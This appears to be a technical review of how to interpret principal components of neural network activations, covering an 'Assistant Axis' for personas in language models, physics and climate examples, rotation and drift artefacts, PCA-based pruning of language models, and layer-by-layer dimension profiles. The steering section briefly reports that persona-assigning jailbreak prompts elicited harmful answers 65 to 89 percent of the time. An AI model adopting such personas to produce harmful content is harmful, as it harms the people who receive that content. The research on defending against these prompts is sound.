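Another language model labelled each response as full, partial or no role-play. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play. They dropped sets with fewer than ten responses, which left 377 to 463 vectors per model, and centred these vectors before running PCA.

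Explaining 70 percent of the variance took 4 components for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. These numbers describe averages over many responses. Averaging mostly removes the variation due to the question and the wording, which single responses would also show.

Lu and colleagues named the components by looking at the roles at each end. On PC1, "bohemian", "trickster" and "bard" were at one end and "analyst", "evaluator" and "reviewer" at the other, which suggested a scale from role-playing to Assistant-like. To compare models, they correlated how the roles aligned with each component.

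| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the others |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| PC2 | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| PC3 | 0.56 | close to zero |

The names of the later components are tentative. Qwen's PC3 is labeled "empathetic to blunt" and Llama's is labeled "passionate to robotic", both with question marks.

A further test supported the name given to PC1. Lu and colleagues recorded the models' activations while they answered the same questions without a role, then projected the average activation onto the components. This average fell within 3 percent of the end of the range on PC1, but well inside the range on the next nine components.

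It is still unclear whether PC1 follows the persona or the style of the text, since a bard and an analyst write differently. Running the base version of Gemma on the tuned version's responses gave a PC1 with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the tuned version's PC1. Base models may already represent the same personas, as Lu and colleagues suggest, or both versions may be responding to the same differences in wording.

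### Steering and the contrast vector

For their experiments on behaviour, Lu and colleagues used a contrast vector as the main axis instead of PC1. They computed it by subtracting the average of the fully role-playing vectors from the default Assistant's activation, and called it the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, so the angle between them was at most about 45 degrees. They recommend the contrast vector because PC1 may not follow the Assistant in every model. PC1 also depends on the list of roles, so adding many more animals or historical figures might change it. In their tests, the contrast vector worked as well as PC1.

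The steering test added a multiple of this vector to the activations at every token while the model wrote. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to take on a role completely. Qwen, playing an economist, normally said that Alibaba had developed it when asked where it came from, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

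Lu and colleagues also used 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by assigning the model a persona. Without steering, these succeeded between 65 and 89 percent of the time. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the rate significantly, often because the model redirected its answer to something harmless. This supports the name better than the list of roles alone, although the vector may also change other things that distinguish the default from the average role.

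The persona components explained much less of the variance in ordinary activity, between 19.4 and 33.6 percent on 18,777 Assistant responses from a collection of real chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest reflects content and syntax. Persona dominates a dataset in which it is the main thing that varies, but this doesn't show that it is the layer's dominant parameter in general use.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares English contrast vectors in Qwen3-32B with those from 30 other languages. The cosine similarities range from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Runs in the same language also differ. Two English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs 0.886. The standard correction for this noise divides 0.378 by √(0.969 × 0.886), which raises it only to 0.41, so sampling error explains little of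 the difference between English and Swahili.

### Cases from physics and astronomy

Scientific data often come with parameters that researchers already understand. In *Stable and Interpretable Jet Physics with IRC-Safe Equivariant Feature Extraction*, Konar, Ngairangbam and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, by whether a quark or a gluon produced them. They ran PCA on the 384 numbers that each network computes per jet. They then used each component alone to classify the jets, and regressed its scores on about 1,000 known measures of jet shape.

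The table gives results for a network that must respect certain physical symmetries and for one without that requirement. AUC is the probability that a random jet of one class scores higher than a random jet of the other, so 0.5 is chance. R² is the share of a component's variance that the known measures explain.

| Component | AUC, constrained | R², constrained | AUC, unconstrained | R², unconstrained |
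|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| PC2 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| PC3 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

PC1 separates the classes almost as well as the complete networks, which reach about 0.90. This is unsurprising, because the networks were trained to separate these classes. The known measures also predict PC1 almost perfectly, so it can accurately be called either "quark versus gluon" or "a combination of jet-shape measures". PC2 of the constrained network is nearly useless for classification, but the measures explain 89 percent of its variance, so it isn't noise. Konar and colleagues averaged the scores over ten training runs, which works only if the components have the same order and sign in each run.

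PCA can also fail to isolate a parameter that clearly affects the data. In *A Generative Model for Disentangling Galaxy Photometric Parameters*, Leung, Yan and Yin (2025) applied PCA to simulated galaxy images, not to a network layer. No single component predicted a galaxy's total brightness or radius (R² was near zero for both). All 64 components together reached an R² of only 0.467 for brightness and 0.137 for radius. The simulation placed galaxies anywhere in the frame, so position probably accounted for much of the variation in pixel values.

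An input parameter sometimes correlates with lower components rather than the first. *Noninvasive Temperature Measurements in Tissue-Simulating Phantoms Using a Solid-State Near-Infrared Sensor* applies PCA to 700 infrared spectra. The PC1 scores hardly change with temperature, while the PC2 to PC5 scores correlate with it.

### Axes that rotate or swap

Components with nearly equal eigenvalues can swap or rotate into each other, which is why split-half tests compare whole subspaces. Climate scientists, who call the components empirical orthogonal functions, use a rule of thumb from North and colleagues to detect this problem. Shea (2010), in the support message *Re: on the EOF variance*, gives the sampling error of an eigenvalue as

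λ√(2/N)

If an eigenvalue's error is close to the gap between it and the next eigenvalue, the two components may not be separable. With 200 inputs, an eigenvalue of 20 has an error of 2, which is small compared with the gap to an eigenvalue of 5 but equal to the gap to one of 18.

The tilt of the axes depends on the ratio of the two eigenvalues, as Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On sampling errors in empirical orthogonal functions*, show. For normally distributed data, with ρ as the smaller eigenvalue divided by the larger, the typical tilt in radians is about

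√(ρ/N) / (1 − ρ)

With 200 inputs, eigenvalues of 20 and 5 give a tilt of 3 degrees. Eigenvalues of 20 and 18 give 38 degrees. The formula is not exact for a tilt this large, but the result still means that the axes are essentially arbitrary. Reducing that tilt to 10 degrees would take about 3,000 inputs.

Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, measured how often patterns switch rank in repeated runs of the same climate models. In observation-based data, two pressure patterns over the Southern Hemisphere explain shares of the variance that differ by only one percentage point. Depending on the model, between 0 and 93 percent of runs ranked them in the opposite order. Rates near 50 percent suggest that chance decides the order, while a rate of 93 percent suggests that the model consistently reverses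 it.

The remedy is to match components by direction instead of rank. Shields and colleagues describe comparing each component with a reference pattern, picking the best match and flipping its sign if the correlation is negative. If two eigenvalues are too close, it is safer to interpret the plane spanned by their components than each component separately.

### Parameters that merge

As the first section explained, PC1 can follow the sum of two unrelated parameters if their directions aren't perpendicular. *An Introduction to Probability and Stochastic Processes*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with three measured variables. Two of them, x and z, are independent and have variance 1, and the third is y = −x − z. The covariance matrix is

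C = [ 1  −1  0 ; −1  2  −1 ; 0  −1  1 ]

PC1 points along (1, −2, 1) and accounts for 75 percent of the variance. PC2 points along (−1, 0, 1) and accounts for the remaining 25 percent. The PC1 scores are proportional to x − 2y + z, which equals 3(x + z) here.

PC1 combines x and z because both affect y. A change in x moves the data along (1, −1, 0) and a change in z moves it along (0, −1, 1), directions 60 degrees apart. PC1 has a correlation of 0.71 with each variable, so someone with a label only for x might name the axis after x. Regressing PC1 on both labels correctly attributes 50 percent of its variance to each. Shares of uncorrelated parameters add up correctly whatever the angle between their directions.

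Correlated parameters merge too, as mass and speed did earlier, and only new inputs in which they vary independently can fully separate them.

### Curved and periodic parameters

A single parameter can take up several components if the layer represents it along a curve. Suppose t is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the layer represents it as the point (t, t²). PC1 then follows t and holds 79 percent of the variance, while PC2 follows t² and holds the other 21 percent. PC2 looks like a second parameter because its scores have no correlation with t, though they separate values of t near 0 from values near −1 or 1. Adding t² to the regression raises the share of variance attributed to t from 79 to 100 percent.

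Periodic parameters, such as a compass heading, need at least two components. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, a study of brain recordings in which the activity moves around a ring, reads the position on the ring as an angle:

φ = arctan(PC2 / PC1)

Computing the angle in software requires the two-argument arctangent (`atan2`), because opposite points on the ring have the same ratio of components. The angle's starting point and direction are arbitrary, because the two components have about equal variance.

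Regressing activations on the heading in degrees badly underestimates the share of their variance that the heading explains. If the headings are spread evenly from −180 to 180 degrees and the activations lie on a perfect circle, the regression attributes only 30 percent of the variance to the heading, even though the heading determines the activations completely. Regressing on the sine and cosine of the heading gives the correct 100 percent.

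The principal components may not show more complicated curves. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows three very different datasets with identical principal components. One is a line that traces the outline of a dinosaur. Plotting the scores, instead of only correlating them with labels, would reveal the difference.

### Waves without oscillation

When the rows of the matrix follow one another in time, like the time steps of a simulation or the successive tokens of a text, the scores often look like waves. These waves can appear even if nothing oscillates.

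The simplest case is a random walk, in which every row equals the previous one plus an independent random step. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows that in many dimensions, the scores of component k at time t approach

√(2λₖ/n) cos(πkt/n)

where n is the number of steps and λₖ is on the scale of XXᵀ. PC1 completes half a wave over the recording and PC2 a full one. For a long walk the eigenvalues fall as 1/k², so PC1 holds 61 percent of the variance and PC2 15 percent. Plotting one against the other gives a smooth parabola that looks like an orderly path. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

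Small differences in timing have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all follow one signal z(t), each with its own strength aᵢ and a small delay or lead τᵢ. The response of neuron i is then approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The second term adds a component shaped like the signal's rate of change, although there is only one signal.

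Waves can also appear in the loadings. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) connects the components to Fourier waves for grids where every position behaves alike. The covariance between two positions then depends only on their separation, and if the grid wraps around, the eigenvectors of any such covariance matrix are waves. Flattened maps from an image network may nearly meet this condition, so wave-shaped loadings there don't necessarily reflect anything specific in the images.

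One way to test whether drift could produce the waves is to multiply each step between successive rows by a random sign, add the steps up again and repeat the PCA. If similar waves appear, drift is enough to explain them. Shuffling the rows doesn't work as a test, because PCA ignores their order. Another check is to analyse only half of the recording. A real oscillation will keep the same period, while waves produced by drift will shrink to fit the shorter recording.

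### More features than dimensions

If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some of them can't have an axis of their own. For example, if a two-dimensional layer represents three uncorrelated features with equal variance along directions 120 degrees apart, the variance is the same in every direction. The covariance matrix then has two equal eigenvalues, so the choice of axes is arbitrary. Even if an axis lay exactly along one feature's direction, its scores would have a correlation of only 0.82 with that feature, because the other two also contribute to the scores.

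Regression on labels still gives each feature its correct share of one third, but we need to know the three features to run it. We would infer two equally important parameters from the spectrum alone.

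## Testing whether the network uses the dominant directions

A component may correlate strongly with an input parameter and still have little effect on the network's output. That effect depends partly on how strongly the later layers respond to changes along the component, which the covariance matrix does not measure.

### Variance and sensitivity

Suppose that the output is a single number y and that the activation changes by a small vector δ. To first order, y then changes by g · δ, where the gradient g lists the slopes of y with respect to each coordinate. The sensitivity along component k is sₖ = g · vₖ, with vₖ as the component's direction. Component scores are uncorrelated, so if the gradient is about the same for all inputs,

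Var(y) ≈ Σₖ λₖsₖ²

Each component contributes its variance times its squared sensitivity. In the two-coordinate example, PC1 followed mass and had a variance of 20, and PC2 followed speed and had a variance of 5. Suppose the later layers add 0.2 times the PC1 score to 2 times the PC2 score.

| Component | Variance | Share of layer | Sensitivity | Contribution to output | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
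| PC1 (mass) | 20 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4% |
| PC2 (speed) | 5 | 20% | 2 | 20 | 96% |

Speed dominates the output even though mass dominates the layer. If the two sensitivities were equal, the output shares would be 80 percent for mass and 20 percent for speed, as in the layer.

A language model's output is a probability distribution over the next token. Researchers often measure changes in it with the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, derive a similar product for this case. The divergence is at its minimum when the activation is unchanged, so its slope there is zero and the leading term is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Removing a direction u of length 1 then costs about

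½ (uᵀCu)(uᵀHu)

where C is the average of xxᵀ over tokens. The first bracket measures the size of the activations along u and the second the model's sensitivity. This holds only for small changes. It also uses one average H for all tokens, so it misses any link between a token's activation and its sensitivity.

### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested how well variance reflects a feature's role in a network, using a task where they already knew that role. They trained small networks to compute two independent features of a list of binary inputs, with a separate output for each. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The trained networks got both right on held-out data.

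*Representation biases*, a follow-up article by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the 64-unit last hidden layer, and the hard feature for about 5 percent. On a plot of the first two components, the inputs formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. The hard feature appeared on the third component (PC3). Each additional easy feature the network had to learn moved the hard feature down one component, so with four easy features it appeared on PC6.

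With a tenfold gap in variance, the two values of the easy feature lie about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as far apart as those of the hard one. The output layer must therefore be about 3.2 times as sensitive along the hard direction to produce equally confident predictions for both features.

Interventions supported this. Lampinen and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of this vector. They could flip the network's answer about either feature for every input without affecting its answer about the other, except when they used extremely large multiples of the hard feature's vector. Much smaller multiples were enough to flip the answer about the hard feature.

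The order of learning explains part of the gap in variance. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately, and its variance kept growing while they learned the hard one. Training the networks on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still had more variance.

The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, to check whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can combine "at least one" with "not both", or detect "only the first" and "only the second" separately. These methods produce different intermediate patterns in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues therefore regressed the activations on every possible pattern of the four inputs, which accounts for any function of them. The gap disappeared only when they had trained the hard feature first and used this regression. Regressing on the final odd-or-even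 label alone understates how much of the layer is used to compute the hard feature.

Factors other than complexity also influence variance. Features present in 10 percent of the training examples had less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In transformers that reported several features in sequence, the earlier ones tended to have more variance. Harder features sometimes had more variance than easier ones. This eventually happened, by a slight margin, in networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. ResNets that classified single objects also gave shape more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

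Giving every direction equal weight would not solve the problem because, as the follow-up article points out, two outputs can depend on at most two directions of the last hidden layer. Movement in the other 62 directions has no effect on the outputs.

### Keeping only the leading components

One way to test the leading components is to discard all the others. Harley and colleagues did this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In every block, about 100 components were enough for two of their three classifiers, one that compares an image with its ten nearest neighbours and one that compares it with the average of each class. In the last three of the eight blocks, two or three components gave all three classifiers 90 percent of the network's accuracy.

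These classifiers are separate from the network, so their results show what information the components contain. But the network's later layers may get that information from other directions.

Feeding the projected activations back into the network tests more directly whether it uses the dominant directions. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only two components in one of their networks, it still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they dropped the leading components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

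*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), a paper from the company fraQtl AI Research, reports a similar test on GPT-2. Salfati projected the residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 onto its leading components and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
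|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| all 768 | 100% | 47 |

Salfati found the directions using 8,192 tokens and measured perplexity on only 16 held-out samples, but sampling error can't plausibly explain a 73-fold increase.

The result shows that the 760 discarded directions matter together, even though they hold only 5 percent of the variance. The eight kept directions may matter too, but testing that would require removing them and keeping the other 760. The table also has no comparison with eight random directions, which would hold about 1 percent of the variance on average and might do even worse.

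Salfati argues that importance equals variance times sensitivity, and that PCA ignores sensitivity. But Salfati also reports that sensitivity is approximately uniform across all 768 directions. If so, importance would be proportional to variance, and the first eight components would hold about 95 percent of both. Salfati instead concludes that importance is spread broadly and that no direction is safe to discard.

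A mismatch of units may explain the contradiction. Salfati measured sensitivity by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 percent of each token's vector length, which tests the response to a relative change. But the variance is in absolute units, and a few massive activations make up most of it in GPT-2. The comparable measure is the variance of activations scaled to unit length, which is probably spread over many more directions. If so, keeping only eight directions would destroy most of what the model uses, even if importance followed this relative variance exactly.

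The paper's other evidence comes from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in one layer that correlate best with directions in another. In Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the top 128 PCA directions at block 15 with the top 128 CCA directions for predicting block 31. The two sets overlapped by 4 percent, which Salfati describes as 96 percent uncorrelated. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 3 percent (128/4,096).

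This evidence is weaker than it seems. CCA rescales the activations so that variance doesn't affect how it ranks directions, so there is little reason to expect its directions to match PCA's. It also predicts the activations of a later block, not the model's output. With 4,096 coordinates per layer and 8,192 tokens, CCA can find strong correlations by chance, although the paper's regularisation limits this. Directions fitted to chance correlations would also overlap with PCA's by about 3 percent.

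### Shrinking models with PCA

Engineers have used PCA to shrink networks with only modest losses, which suggests that low-variance directions are not generally essential. In an early example, *Principal Component Networks*, Waleffe and Rekatsinas (2020) trained wide image networks for a few passes over the data, cut them down to their high-variance directions and then continued training. One network lost 96 percent of its weights, and its accuracy still rose from 75.2 to 77.3 percent. This shows that a small subspace is enough to learn the task, but the original network may still have used the deleted directions, since further training could move whatever the network needed into the remaining ones.

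Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, deleted directions from finished language models, mostly without further training. Their method works block by block:

1. Run sample text through the model, record the normalised activations and compute the eigenvectors of XᵀX.
2. Rotate the model's coordinates onto these eigenvectors by changing the weights. Rotation leaves vector lengths unchanged, so normalisation has the same effect as before and the model's output stays the same.
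3. Delete the last coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.
4. Run the text through the partly shrunk model to get the activations for the next block.

The first step omits centring. This suits deletion because centring would hide a direction with a large but constant value, which has no variance. Such a direction may still be essential, as with the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B.

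The next table compares these results with Salfati's. The last column divides the perplexity after deletion by the original perplexity.

| Model | Directions kept | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 70% | 9.33 | 9.85 | 1.06 |
| OPT 66B | 50% | 9.33 | 11.39 | 1.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 90% | 5.47 | 5.89 | 1.08 |
| Llama-2 7B | 70% | 5.47 | 8.12 | 1.5 |
| Llama-2 7B | 50% | 5.47 | 17.17 | 3.1 |
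| GPT-2 (Salfati) | 33% | 47 | 145 | 3.1 |
| GPT-2 (Salfati) | 1% | 47 | 3,441 | 73 |

The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ashkboos and colleagues mostly deleted 10 to 30 percent of the directions, while Salfati deleted at least two thirds. Deleting half the directions tripled perplexity in Llama-2 7B, and deleting two thirds tripled it in GPT-2. The models and procedures differ, so the match is partly a coincidence, but in both cases performance worsens quickly as more directions are deleted.

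Another difference is that Ashkboos and colleagues scaled every token's vector to the same length before computing the components. In their sequences of 2,048 tokens, one massive token therefore contributes only 0.05 percent of the total squared length, so it can't dominate the components as it does in the raw residual stream.

Performance on other tests can fall substantially even when perplexity rises only a little. Ashkboos and colleagues deleted 30 percent of the directions in Llama-2 7B and measured its average score on five reasoning and common-sense tasks. The score fell from 69.0 to 51.5 percent when they computed the directions from activations on Wikipedia text, but only to 57.9 percent when they used Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. Which directions seem dispensable therefore depends on the sample text.

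Losing the same fraction of variance does more damage in some layers than in others. Ashkboos and colleagues also tried discarding the same fraction of variance at each layer instead of the same number of directions, with the total reduction still close to 25 percent. This change improved perplexity slightly in OPT 6.7B, from 12.10 to 11.94, but worsened it in Llama-2 7B, from 6.84 to 7.63.

Deleting directions in one block also changes the activations in later blocks. *IrekoGPT* (2026) notes that the components computed at each step reflect the shifts caused by earlier deletions. *IntraSlice* (2026) reports that PCA between blocks keeps later activations low-rank, so it applies PCA inside the blocks instead. Compressing the outputs of individual steps inside a block disturbs later activations less, because these outputs are often much smaller than the residual stream.

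### Adding sensitivity to the choice

Thrash and colleagues tested directly whether sensitivity improves on variance. In Llama-3.2-3B, they changed activations by the same total amount in different directions. Changes in directions with higher sensitivity according to H generally affected the output more.

They then used both C and H to choose which directions to delete. If H is the same in every direction, their criterion reduces to SliceGPT's. When 30 percent of the directions in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B were deleted, perplexity rose from 11.76 to 57.17 with SliceGPT's choice and to 30.14 with the sensitivity-aware choice. Average accuracy on common-sense and knowledge tasks differed much less between the two methods, falling from 60.6 percent to 47.4 percent with SliceGPT's choice and to 49.4 percent with the sensitivity-aware choice.

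Part of the perplexity gap comes from the text used to choose the directions. When Thrash and colleagues replaced educational web pages with RedPajama, another text collection, SliceGPT's perplexity fell to 36.77, while their own method's hardly changed, at 29.58. Using sensitivity still lowered perplexity, but by about 7 points instead of 27.

These results reconcile the two positions. The lowest-variance directions usually contribute little individually, because only very high sensitivity could make up for such small variance, but enough of them together can matter a great deal. Among directions with similar variance, those the network is less sensitive to are safer to delete.

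### Removing, keeping and moving

A researcher can test whether a network uses a particular component by removing it, keeping only it, or moving activations along it. In each test, the researcher should feed the changed activations back into the original network and compare the results with those for random directions, because any sufficiently large change will affect the output.

**Removing** a component sets its score to the average for every input:

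x′ = x − v vᵀ(x − μ)

where v is the component's direction and μ is the mean activation. Using the mean instead of zero preserves any constant that the network depends on. Massive tokens need their own mean, because moving them to the overall mean would delete their large values.

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing principal components from LLaMA-7B-Chat at layers where the representation changes sharply. Removing PC1 mainly changed the format of the answers. Removing PC2 or PC3 affected how the model summarised its reasoning to reach a conclusion, while removing lower components, down to the tenth, had little effect. This suggests that the model uses its dominant direction, though more for form than for content. However, removing a larger component also changes the activations more, so size alone could explain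 part of this ranking.

Removing a random direction instead is a poor control for size. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a random direction holds 0.13 percent of the variance on average, while PC1 may hold 90 percent. A better control moves each activation by the same distance along a random direction r of length 1:

x′ = x − r vᵀ(x − μ)

If removing PC1 changes the output more than the random-direction control does, the network is more sensitive to PC1 than to a typical direction. If removing PC1 changes it less, PC1's influence comes mainly from its large variance. It helps to repeat the control with many random directions. It also helps to include some directions given by the difference between the activations of two random inputs, because activations rarely move along a purely random direction and the network's response to such a movement may be unusual.

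**Keeping only** the first k components replaces x with

x′ = μ + V Vᵀ(x − μ)

where the columns of V are the components. One comparison keeps k random directions, and another keeps enough random directions to match the variance. For Salfati's eight components, the second comparison would need about 730 of the 768 directions to hold 95 percent of the variance on average. If the model worked much better with those 730 than with the eight components, the share of variance alone would be a poor guide to what the model needs.

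**Moving** along a component adds a multiple of it to the activation:

x′ = x + c√λ v

Here √λ is the standard deviation of the scores, so c = 1 is a typical distance. The control is a push of the same length along a random direction. Larger values of c move the activations outside their normal range, where even a random push may disrupt the output. Moving along a component that correlates with mass should change the network's output for mass but not for speed, as in the experiment with easy and hard features. Steering along the Assistant Axis applies the same kind of test to personas.

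Negative results can mislead if the network stores the same parameter along two directions. Removing either one might have no effect, even though removing both would destroy the information. Positive results can also mislead. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong push along one direction can override other mechanisms that normally contribute, making that direction seem like the only mechanism involved.

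They also point out that researchers usually use PCA or regression to choose which directions to test, so they may never test a low-variance direction that matters. Checking many kinds of output helps find these missed directions. If the network still answers questions about mass when only the leading components remain, but fails on questions about whether a sum is odd, some of the discarded directions must matter for the second task.

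## How the spectrum changes from layer to layer

A depth profile plots one statistic, such as the effective rank, against the layer number. Researchers usually interpret a falling curve as compression and a rising one as expansion. Some studies of language models find that the middle layers use the fewest dimensions and others find that they use the most, but both can be true because the studies measure different things.

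### Drawing a profile

Every point on the curve needs the same inputs, tokens, pooling and sample size. Otherwise, a change in procedure can look like a change in the network. Even with equal sample sizes, finite-sample error flattens peaks unless the researcher uses the corrected participation ratio.

All layers of a transformer's residual stream have the same number of coordinates, but the layers of an image network and the steps inside a transformer block often have different numbers. It therefore helps to report both the raw statistic, which shows how many directions a layer uses, and the statistic divided by the number of coordinates, which shows how much of the available space the layer uses.

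Each layer also needs its own baseline from an untrained copy of the network, because random weights reshape activations too, and their effect can build up with depth. Repeating the analysis on separate sets of inputs shows which differences between layers are larger than the sampling error.

Measuring at closely spaced layers is more reliable. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance jumped from 59 to 93 percent between layers 2 and 3, and one measurement per quarter of the depth could not have shown where that jump occurred. The last layer needs particular care because many software libraries return its activations after the final normalisation, which sharply lowered PC1's share in Pythia-160M.

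### Image classifiers and intrinsic dimension

In the influential paper *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally, across the layers of image classifiers. It rose over the first layers and then fell towards the output. Unlike the statistics of the variance spectrum, intrinsic dimension accounts for curvature. A circle takes up two principal components but has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

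The estimate relies on distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power d. If d is large, a slightly larger distance takes in many more points, so a point's nearest neighbours are all almost equally far away. Let μᵢ be the distance from point i to its second-nearest neighbour, divided by the distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly around i, μ has the density d/μ^(d+1), and the value of d that best fits N points is

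d = N / Σᵢ log μᵢ

If the second neighbour is typically 10 percent farther away than the first, log μ averages about 0.1, and the intrinsic dimension is about 10.

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani and colleagues found that transformers that process images or proteins have a similar early peak, then a valley, and sometimes a less distinct second peak.

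### The compression valley

The best-known evidence for compression in language models comes from prompt entropy, the matrix-based entropy over the tokens of a single text. Skean and colleagues measured it in three models on WikiText. In Pythia-410M, which predicts each token from the ones before it, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. In BERT, which is trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, it stayed high throughout. In Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text, it varied less across layers than in Pythia. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion weights, the larger ones had a deeper drop in the middle layers.

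Skean and colleagues attribute the valley to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next item in a sequence. AIM, an image transformer trained to predict the next patch, also had a valley, while four image transformers with other training objectives changed more gradually with depth.

Autoregressive training alone doesn't explain the deep valley, because Mamba also learns by predicting the next token and doesn't have one. BERT and Pythia also differ in size, training text and design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Variance can also concentrate in DINOv2, an image transformer that isn't autoregressive. The intervention on massive activations described earlier is stronger evidence about the cause, because it removed the low entropy from trained autoregressive models without changing their objective.

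More recent work finds similar curves in newer models, with some variation. In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of every layer in two instruction-tuned models. In Qwen3-4B, entropy started high, fell, then rose to a peak at layer 28 (the last layer is 35). In Llama-3.1-8B, it dropped sharply after the first layer, then climbed to a peak around layer 27 of 32.

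The absolute values in that study are very low. The peak of 0.469 in Qwen3-4B corresponds to an effective rank of 1.6, assuming natural logarithms. The values are probably low because the analysis averages activations over many blocks of 32 tokens and doesn't subtract the mean. Averaging makes the rows more alike, so their shared mean dominates the matrix.

Goel and colleagues also repeated the analysis on only the 30 percent of tokens after which the model's next-token predictions were least certain. The entropy varied 36 to 48 percent less between prompts, depending on the depth, and the curve kept its shape. This doesn't rule out massive activations as the cause, because the filter probably keeps the first token, after which the model has little context for its prediction.

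### The valley after centring

Skean and colleagues did not subtract the mean from the data, so the valley they found could have come from a large vector shared by all tokens. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, found a valley even after subtracting the mean.

For each prompt and layer, Eliasof subtracts the average token vector and computes the covariance between every pair of token positions. A prompt of T tokens gives a T × T matrix, whose non-zero eigenvalues match those from an ordinary PCA of the prompt's tokens up to a constant factor. Each row and column corresponds to a token position, so the matrix also shows which parts of the prompt vary together.

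The study covers 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, with up to 120 questions for each combination. In all 14 models, the effective rank fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose. The main analysis sampled only five depths, so the location of the minimum is approximate, but the minimum also appeared in smaller tests that measured every layer.

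The later rise in effective rank reflects the structure of the task. In yes-or-no questions, the late layers mainly link the context to the answer options. In tasks that test knowledge or ask for a completion, they link the options more strongly to one another. Eliasof therefore describes the layers as first compressing the prompt and then comparing the answers.

Centring rules out a shared mean as the main cause, but it does not rule out a first token with massive activations, because that token dominates the centred matrix almost as much as the original.

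### A high-dimensional phase in the middle layers

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found nearly the opposite profile. They studied OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates. They drew five separate sets of 10,000 sequences from each of three text collections. Each sequence was 20 words long, counting punctuation marks as words. They represented every sequence by its last token and estimated the intrinsic dimension at each layer.

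Their estimator generalises the formula above by comparing a point's 2k-th neighbour with its k-th. Very close neighbours mostly reflect noise, while distant ones reflect the curvature of the data. The researchers therefore varied k and chose a value in a range where the estimate hardly changed.

The intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10 throughout, far below 4,096. In four of the models, it had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly ended by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second peak near the output, which was as high as the first only in OLMo.

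Two baselines suggest that the main peak reflects something the models learned about language. The dimension stayed low at every layer when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, and untrained models had no peak. Extending the sequences to 128 tokens gave very similar results in Pythia and OPT, so the short texts don't explain the peak.

Better models tended to reach the peak in earlier layers. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, the layer where the peak began had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average prediction error. The height of the peak had a correlation of −0.46 with the error, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The 15 points come from only five models, so they are not independent and provide weaker evidence than 15 independent points would.

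A dimension doesn't show whether two layers arrange the inputs in the same way. To test this, Cheng and colleagues used information imbalance. For each input i, they found its nearest neighbour j in layer A and looked up how j ranks among the neighbours of i in layer B. Averaging these ranks r over all N inputs gives

Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) Σᵢ rᵢⱼ

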